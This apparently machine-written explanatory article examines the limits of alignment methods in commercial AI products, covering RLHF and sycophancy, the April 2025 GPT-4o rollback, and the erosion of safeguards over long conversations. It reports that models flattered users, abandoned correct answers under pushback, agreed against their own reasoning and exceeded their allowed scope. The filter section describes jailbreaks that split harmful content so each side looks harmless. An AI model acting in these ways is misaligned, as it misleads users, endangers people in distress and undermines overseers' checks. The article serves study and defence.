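# Where Alignment Methods Fall Short in Commercial AI Products, and What Testing Before Release Must Cover

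## What does a commercial product require of an AI model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one piece at a time. Companies sell these models as chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT; as programming interfaces (APIs), through which other firms send text to a model and pay by volume; and as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that builds or runs a product on it is the deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas an airline that uses another company's model in its support chat is only a deployer.

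Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its designers intend, which includes answering truthfully, following legitimate instructions and declining to help with serious harm. Most of that work happens in training, before customers use the model. Customers use a deployed system, which combines the model with its system prompt, filters, tools, memory, data sources and serving software. Alignment training changes only the model, but a failure can begin in any part of the system or in the way two parts interact.

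### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a traveller types "cancel my flight and refund me" into an airline's support chat. The airline's application adds other text to this message before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first and contains the airline's standing instructions, such as to discuss only travel and to pass any refund above $100 to a human. Next come the earlier turns of the conversation and the product's memory, which is made up of any notes it has stored about this customer. The application may also search the airline's policy documents and add the passages that match the question, a step that engineers call retrieval. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with markers to show which part came from whom.

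The text then travels to the servers that run the model. A filter (a separate classifier) may score the text first and block, flag or reroute it if the score suggests harm. The serving software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), schedules the job alongside other customers' jobs and runs the model, which produces its response one token at a time. The software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers.

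To cancel the flight, the model has to affect something outside the conversation, so it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing a function's name and the values to pass to it. The harness, which is ordinary code around the model, executes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. A second filter may check that reply before the traveller sees it.

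A fluent final reply is weak evidence that the task went well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, where a booking agent may say it has booked the flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's engineers also evaluate the harness and the model together, since neither completes a task alone.

### Who controls each part

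For questions of alignment, it is useful to define "AI infrastructure" broadly, as the models, serving software, filters, tool connections and cloud platforms on which AI products run. News coverage often uses the term more narrowly, for data centres and chips. Different parties control different components of the broader infrastructure, roughly as follows.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
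|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text and tool calls | Developer |
| System prompt | Sets standing instructions for one product | Deployer |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Supply facts and history | Deployer, though outsiders and users may have written the content |
| Tools and harness | Execute the model's tool calls | Deployer, or a supplier of agent software |
| Filters | Block, flag or reroute inputs and outputs | Developer, deployer or both |
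| Serving software and cloud platform | Run the model on shared machines | Developer or a cloud company |
| Message | States the request | User |

Most deployers do not change the model itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. Seventy per cent relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. In the interviews, 17 of 20 teams used closed models, which only the developer can inspect or alter. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and the researchers advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the industry. Still, it seems clear that deployers usually answer to customers for behaviour they can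 steer only through text and surrounding code.

Developers draw the boundary in much the same place. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document covers the model, not the entire product. Memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies are separate layers. The *Model Spec* (2025) also states that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk.

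### What alignment training does

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers train it to do both in later stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal responses, some written by humans and some by existing models.

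In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which the developer trains on people's choices between pairs of responses. Commercial training combines several such signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, agreement with the Model Spec, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that their weighting shapes the model's behaviour. A developer can therefore change that behaviour considerably by giving one signal more weight, without changing any of the goals.

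Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also take feedback from AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done this since 2023 with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. It published a new version of those principles in January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to generate conversations in which the principles matter, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses, all for use in training. Developers train for personality in a similar way. In an interview reproduced in the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes a loop in which the model writes queries relevant to a trait such as curiosity, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait.

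OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, as a public target that anyone can compare with a model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and explained the reasons for its rules, because it expects reasons to carry over to new situations better than bare commands. Neither company claims that its models fully match its document. OpenAI gives four causes of mismatch: training can lag behind the latest revision; it can accidentally teach the wrong thing; it can never cover every situation that arises in real use; and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

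All of these stages change the model's weights. Filters run separately, before and after the model, so a company can replace one without retraining it.

According to the RLHF Book's chapter, developers now use RLHF more to improve performance than safety. The chapter describes RLHF as the final training stage before release and the quickest place to add a feature. It also lists other things a usable product needs, including fast responses, suitable tools and a clear interface.

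### What the product needs, and how much of it training supplies

A company that sells access to a model needs failures to be rare even at high volume. The model must behave consistently across updates, follow each customer's rules, and respond at a tolerable speed and cost. If the product acts for people, it must stay within the permission they gave, and the company must be able to trace and undo any fault. Alignment training directly targets some of these requirements but barely addresses others.

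Volume is the requirement that outsiders most easily underrate. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Suppose that each user holds one conversation a week, and that one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong in some particular way:

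1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 failures a week.

That is about 1,700 a day from a model that behaves properly in 99.999% of conversations. The failure rate is illustrative, not measured, and one conversation per user a week is probably too low. ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users in the summer of 2026, when the same rate would have meant 10,000 failures a week, so the number of failures can rise by a fifth without the model getting any worse. There is also traffic outside ChatGPT. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 150 trillion a week.

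Alignment training targets the failure rate only as an average. RLHF raises the average score that the reward model gives, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations barely changes that score. An average also doesn't show which requests fail. Suppose two support agents each handle ten equally common kinds of request and succeed 90% of the time. The first fails about one time in ten on every kind. The second handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on the tenth, such as refunds for cancelled connections. Their average scores are the same, but the second agent never works for customers who need those refunds.

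Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is about 98%. The 98% matters to a programmer who can discard bad drafts, while a business whose customers each get one attempt is closer to the 42%. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore uses "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions, not for a single pass through a benchmark.

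A guarantee must hold in every case, including untested ones, so even a perfect run of repeated attempts does not provide one. Ordinary code sometimes can. If the airline's refund function rejects any amount above $100, neither the traveller's wording nor a model error can get a larger refund, provided that the check is correct and no other route to the money exists. Training only makes the model less likely to request such a refund.

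Stability across updates is a separate requirement from quality. A deployer writes its prompts, tests and harness around the habits of one particular model, and a better model may have different habits. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade would break their workflows. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. They describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a provider's model update changes how an agent plans and uses tools even though the team has not changed its own code or prompts. Alignment training does not ordinarily aim to keep behavior the same from one version to the next, so deployers who want that have to test for it, using a fixed set of tasks that the old version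 passed and the new one should pass too.

The commercial need that training targets most directly is obedience to a customer's rules. OpenAI trains its models to follow what it calls a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, the deployer and the user carry different levels of authority. A few hard rules, such as the refusal to help with a bomb, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults that a deployer or user may change. For example, a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and end users. But this training teaches the general skill of following such instructions. The airline's refund policy first reaches the model in the system prompt, and only the airline is in a position to check how reliably the model applies it.

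Delay and cost are mostly outside the scope of alignment training, and their importance depends on the product. Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed on this point, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, largely because they do background work that would take a person even longer. Five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, including the makers of voice agents, for whom delay was the main obstacle. To save money, some deployers use smaller models for simple subtasks, and developers sell cheaper models for that market. The Albanian-language outlet Mesazhi, in *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*, reported OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to the flagship's performance at a fifth of the cost. These choices also affect safety, because each extra filter or longer stretch of reasoning that might prevent a failure adds expense and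 delay.

Permission matters more now that products act for people. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called dots, which can sign in to a user's accounts on websites and pay for purchases. Training addresses this in part. The Model Spec includes guidance on side effects, such as keeping actions in proportion to the task and preferring reversible steps. But according to Mesazhi, OpenAI abandoned the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it went outside its set scope too often in tests. This suggests that training does not yet reliably keep models within scope, even at a leading developer. Much of the control comes from the surrounding software. A dot can pay only after the user confirms the payment, and OpenAI's *Developer Blog* lists isolated environments, automatic review and a distinct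 identity for each agent among the company's controls on its own persistent agents.

Faults are harder to trace in an AI product than in conventional software. Lyu and colleagues point out that when an agent misbehaves, there may be no single faulty line to repair, because the cause can lie in the model, the harness, a tool interface or an interaction among them. Alignment training does not supply the records an engineer needs to tell these causes apart, so the deployer has to log the prompts, tool calls and results, and the model version used.

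A company can sometimes undo a fault in a model before it can explain the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of truth or their interests. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Days later OpenAI still had only an "early assessment" of the cause, which was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have done harm in combination. Restoring the old model ends the fault for new conversations with a chat assistant, but it does not reverse any emails an agent has already sent or purchases it has paid for.

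## Why does training on human preferences leave failures that reach users?

The reward model in RLHF learns from people's choices, and people sometimes choose the more pleasing response over the more accurate one. If they do so consistently, training makes the model more pleasing and less accurate, even without a bug or an attacker. The best-studied result is sycophancy, and we can use the mathematics to identify fairly precisely where it can arise.

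### From choices to scores

A rater sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks one. Developers commonly turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a number r, its reward, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where e is about 2.718. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

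The formula has no term for truth, so if raters lean towards responses that agree with the user, a reward model that fits their choices well will score agreement higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore attribute this tilt to the preferences, not to a failure of reward modelling. They also show that its direction depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement, taken across pairs of agreeing and correcting responses. A few pairs in which nearly every rater prefers the correction can therefore outweigh many in which a narrow majority prefers agreement.

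Pairwise choices also lose information about how much better one response is than the other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose responses of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Responses of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts them as 0. The rater will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although the rater's own valuations of B average 4.

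### From scores to behaviour

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer changes the model so as to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The first term is the average score that the reward model gives to the new model's responses. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets how strongly training penalises that drift. A higher β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, while a lower β lets it move further away to get a higher reward.

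The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often start producing nonsense during reinforcement learning.

For a single prompt, the best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward).

In this idealised version, RLHF only reweights responses that the starting model could already produce, so even a very high reward can't introduce a new one. But a response that the starting model writes occasionally can become the usual one if its reward is slightly higher than the alternatives'.

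This example, with invented numbers, shows what goes wrong when the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can give an honest or a flattering answer. The reward is a weighted sum of two signals, quality and user approval.

| Answer | Quality | User approval | Reward with weights 1.0 and 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
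|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking, even though the answers and the judgements of them stay the same. The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower on quality and 0.5 higher on approval, so it ranks higher whenever the weight on approval is more than 0.4 times the weight on quality.

Training magnifies even a small lead like 0.08. If the starting model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time and β is 30, the formula above reduces flattery to about 0.3% under the first weights but raises it to about 73% under the second. The drift penalty gives little protection here because it penalises distance from the starting model, which already gave flattering answers fairly often.

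Real reward models sometimes favour agreement with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had an ordinary fine-tuned model write several responses to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as the number of responses grew, and on the other prompts it fell. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, though commercial reward models may be better or worse than these public ones.

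The same researchers conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it. When users click a thumbs-up button in a chat product, they are judging responses to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The candidate model for April included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

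OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback can favour agreeable responses. This is the reversal shown in the table above, although OpenAI has not disclosed its actual weights. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

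The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the tests of behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, where a small share of users gets the new model and the company compares the results, users seemed to like the candidate.

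Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

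OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease, and it launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and was now testing whether users approved. Casper and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that when human approval is used for both training and testing, failures in the two will coincide.

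The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back four days after the release started.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would describe the known limitations of even minor updates.

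### Does preference training deserve the blame?

There is now good evidence that models acquire much of their sycophancy before preference training, even though the GPT-4o case makes that training look like the main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models whose makers had published a copy from each stage of training. Every copy was tested for whether it abandons a correct answer under pushback, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

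After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning that based rewards on automatic correctness checks rather than preferences.

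The researchers also looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data activated it about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred responses in the preference data activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves, so some of the bias may have entered that way. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it.

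These results fit together reasonably well if preference training mostly amplifies sycophancy that earlier training already produced. The amplification can be small, as in most of the open models, or large enough to force a rollback. Correcting only the reward model would probably leave some sycophancy.

### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

In most tests of sycophancy, the tester asks a question, pushes back once or a few times, and counts how often the model gives way. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to play a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user was not allowed to concede and had to answer each of the tested model's replies with a new argument. Another model judged whether each reply still held the correct position. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual premise, and the other half contained an implicit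 stereotype.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed, meaning it had asserted the false claim as generally true.

| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
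| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-premise figures include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result, though a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns. The percentages are not estimates of failure in ordinary use, because few users would argue for 25 turns about test topics such as how traffic lights detect cars. They do show that a five-turn test can greatly overstate how well a model holds its position.

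The best figures for ordinary use come from a developer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship advice made up 12% of the conversations but, calculated from these rates, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Here too, sycophancy was more common when users pushed back, appearing in 18% of conversations where the user objected and 9% where the user did not.

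Sycophancy has fallen in Anthropic's tests. The company took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave part of each to newer models as if it were their own history, and graded what they wrote next. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But each company used its own test, and no common measure runs from 2025 to the present, so it is hard to say how much the industry as a whole has improved.

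How sycophantic a model appears depends a good deal on the test. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), existing benchmarks fix the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, and none of them checks how far those choices affect the score. The paper also notes that nobody has compared the automatic judges with human perception. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the older tests do not separate acknowledging a user's feelings from endorsing a false claim. A model could therefore score as sycophantic for being kind, and a developer who trained against that score might get a colder model that was no more truthful.

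### Long conversations

The most serious failures in long conversations involve people in distress. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, said that ChatGPT had assisted in his death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. That same week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates the safeguards.

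Preference training likely leaves failures in long conversations partly because feedback on them is expensive. Raters take much longer to read and compare long conversations than short ones, so a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer judgements if it includes many long ones. Casper and colleagues predicted in 2023 that this trade-off would make RLHF less effective in long conversations. Another reason is that the model's input includes its own earlier replies. Anthropic says that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder for it to change direction after a sycophantic start.

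Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. A model with a constant 2% chance of failing on each turn would fail at least once in about 40% of 25-turn conversations. The rising totals that Tang and colleagues report therefore don't show by themselves that safeguards wear down. When tested on false premises, Claude Sonnet 5 still held its position on 58 of 100 questions after turn 5, then gave in on 20 of those by turn 10. Of the 30 questions on which it still held after turn 15, it gave in on only 2 by turn 20. The risk per turn fell, presumably because the most vulnerable questions had failed early. But OpenAI's statement describes a safeguard that works at first and later stops working. Testing for that would require making the same request early and late in otherwise similar conversations.

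Later figures from OpenAI suggest progress but are incomplete. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not give the rates themselves. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely.

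As part of the May update, a model separate from the one that talks to the user now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that no single conversation reveals. With these changes, safe responses in tests across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though absolute rates were again not reported.

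Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to clearly risky single requests, such as a user in crisis asking for methods of self-harm. That result is reassuring about opening messages, but it is a poor guide to how the model will respond a hundred messages into a conversation. Anthropic described the newer Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns as in line with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so the new model does not seem to have brought a general improvement here.

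### Languages other than English

A reward model learns only from the comparisons it is given. If few of them are in Cantonese, its scores for Cantonese responses depend on how well it generalises from other languages, and so does the behaviour trained on those scores. This could plausibly cause failures, but there is little evidence from deployed systems about how many. For example, all three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used are in English.

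One small study did compare languages in a working product. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. Each of the 27 groups in the test put the same question in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, giving 81 samples. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores differed between languages in 14 groups, by at least 3 points in 5 of them and by 9 in one. Meng was looking for failures such as promises that the institution had not authorised and statements unfit for a public lobby.

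Meng works for a company and calls the study a pilot. With so few samples, some of the differences could be random variation in the responses, and the results don't show which languages are weaker in general. The more useful lesson is that grading answers one at a time cannot reveal when the same customer would have got a different answer in another language, and a high average score can hide the difference.

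A test translated from English would also miss some failures. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to account for regional slang, coded terms, cultural norms and crisis resources, because these affect how people express risk and what a good response contains. In August 2025, for example, ChatGPT referred people in the United States and the United Kingdom to specific national helplines and everyone else to an international directory.

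### The 2023 critique and the replies to it

Researchers had documented many of these problems before the products discussed here existed. The survey by Casper and colleagues grouped the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the training of the main model. It also separated problems that better RLHF could fix from fundamental ones, which would need another method or additional safeguards.

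Several of the fundamental problems come from the limits of human judgement. People reviewing model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters can be misled, so a model can gain reward by sounding confident when it is wrong. Raters also disagree, with reported agreement rates of 63% to 77%, and a single reward function tends to favour the majority's preferences. Other problems would remain even with perfect raters, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, and the failure may appear only when conditions change after release.

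The survey listed sycophancy under raters' biases, which it considered a fixable problem, and said it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to sycophancy. It recommended layering several safeguards that fail in different ways.

Developers have changed their methods since then. AI models now provide much of the feedback, written principles describe the intended behaviour, and newer models reason before they answer. Each change addresses a weakness in the original method, so a defender of current practice could argue that the critique is out of date.

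AI feedback has the strongest case. A model can judge far more responses than people can, including long conversations, and it need not share a user's wish for approval. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach. In its work on relationship advice, for example, Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that led Claude to give way and built artificial conversations around them. It had Claude write two responses to each conversation and a separate copy of Claude grade the responses against the company's constitution. The models that followed were less sycophantic, both on relationships and on other topics.

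Still, Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. A Claude model also graded the results, though Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand. Anthropic's own advice to outside researchers lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common flaw. A more basic problem is that the RLHF objective is the same whoever supplies the reward. An AI grader's reading of a principle is another proxy, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without satisfying the principle. The OLMo 3 result is a reason for caution, because agreement with users' opinions rose most in a stage that involved no human preferences.

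Written principles do less without tests to enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, but the release process had no test for it, and the rule did not stop the launch. The document was useful afterwards as a standard for judging the behaviour a fault.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, so it evidently expected some benefit. Reasoning ought to help if models give way because they lose track of the right answer, but the evidence on sycophancy is discouraging. Among models whose reasoning they could read, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave way. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreement a lie in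 its reasoning and planned to add a correction, then agreed without one. The researchers conclude that the model was pleasing the user, not failing to know better. That interpretation is uncertain because reasoning text may not show what produced a reply, but the knowledge was clearly available.

In a comparison of two versions of OLMo 3, one trained to reason at length and one not, the reasoning version had collapsed on 88% of the false premises after 25 turns, against 90% for the other. It did worse on stereotypes, collapsing on 62% against 44%. Reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model will hold its position, though this is a single pair of small models and larger ones may behave differently.

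Newer methods have probably reduced some of the faults that Casper and colleagues described, particularly where a developer found a specific pattern in real use and trained against it. But improvement from one model to the next is still not reliable. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It addressed these largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and left the training fix for future models. That prompt applies only to claude.ai, so a deployer using the same model through the API would have to write and test its own correction.

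## What do filters catch, and what do they cost?

Developers add filters mainly to stop a narrow range of serious misuse, such as seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, which training alone does not reliably prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without filters on a sample of attacks that testers had written against a filtered system. A Claude model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the attacks, and a version with safety training did so for about 14%. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%.

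Filters provided most of the protection against these attacks. But they also block harmless requests, and because harmful requests are rare, even a good filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### How a production filter works

A filter is often a language model itself, usually smaller than the one it guards and trained to produce a score instead of a reply. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are named after their constitution, a written list of rules that separates permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, from restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. For training data, Sharma and colleagues had a model write requests and answers in both categories, expanded these with translations and paraphrases, and added harmless conversations. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples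 and retrains the filter.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy as input with each piece of content it classifies, so a team can change the policy without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes it as suited to cases where accurate, explainable labels matter more than speed.

Anthropic's first system had one filter for inputs and another for outputs. Testers later found attacks in which each side of the conversation looked harmless by itself, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the response together with the request that led to it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks in the finished product also cover memory, web search results, files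 and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter can't wait for the end. After each token, the output filter that Sharma and colleagues built estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p₁ is the estimate after the first token, p₂ after the second and so on, the score after t tokens is in effect

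max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

The software stops an answer as soon as one of the filter's estimates passes a threshold, so a single odd phrase can stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced that problem by training their newer filter on averages over 16 neighbouring tokens. Stopping the answer also depends on ordinary code working properly. During the 2025 tests, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged harmful content.

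The product then either refuses the request or sends it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code along with a reason for stopping, so a customer that doesn't check the reason could show its users an empty or half-finished answer.

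Choosing a threshold is largely a decision about how many harmless requests to block. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful blocks, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Compared with the unfiltered model, the system could block at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and at most 5 points more of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. It could also block at most 5% of WildChat's single-message requests.

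Running another language model over every token takes a lot of computation, so developers first run a check that needs less. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only escalates requests and does not refuse them.

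*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that used little compute rejected most of the negative examples. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its lower-compute tier screens for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get around the safeguards.

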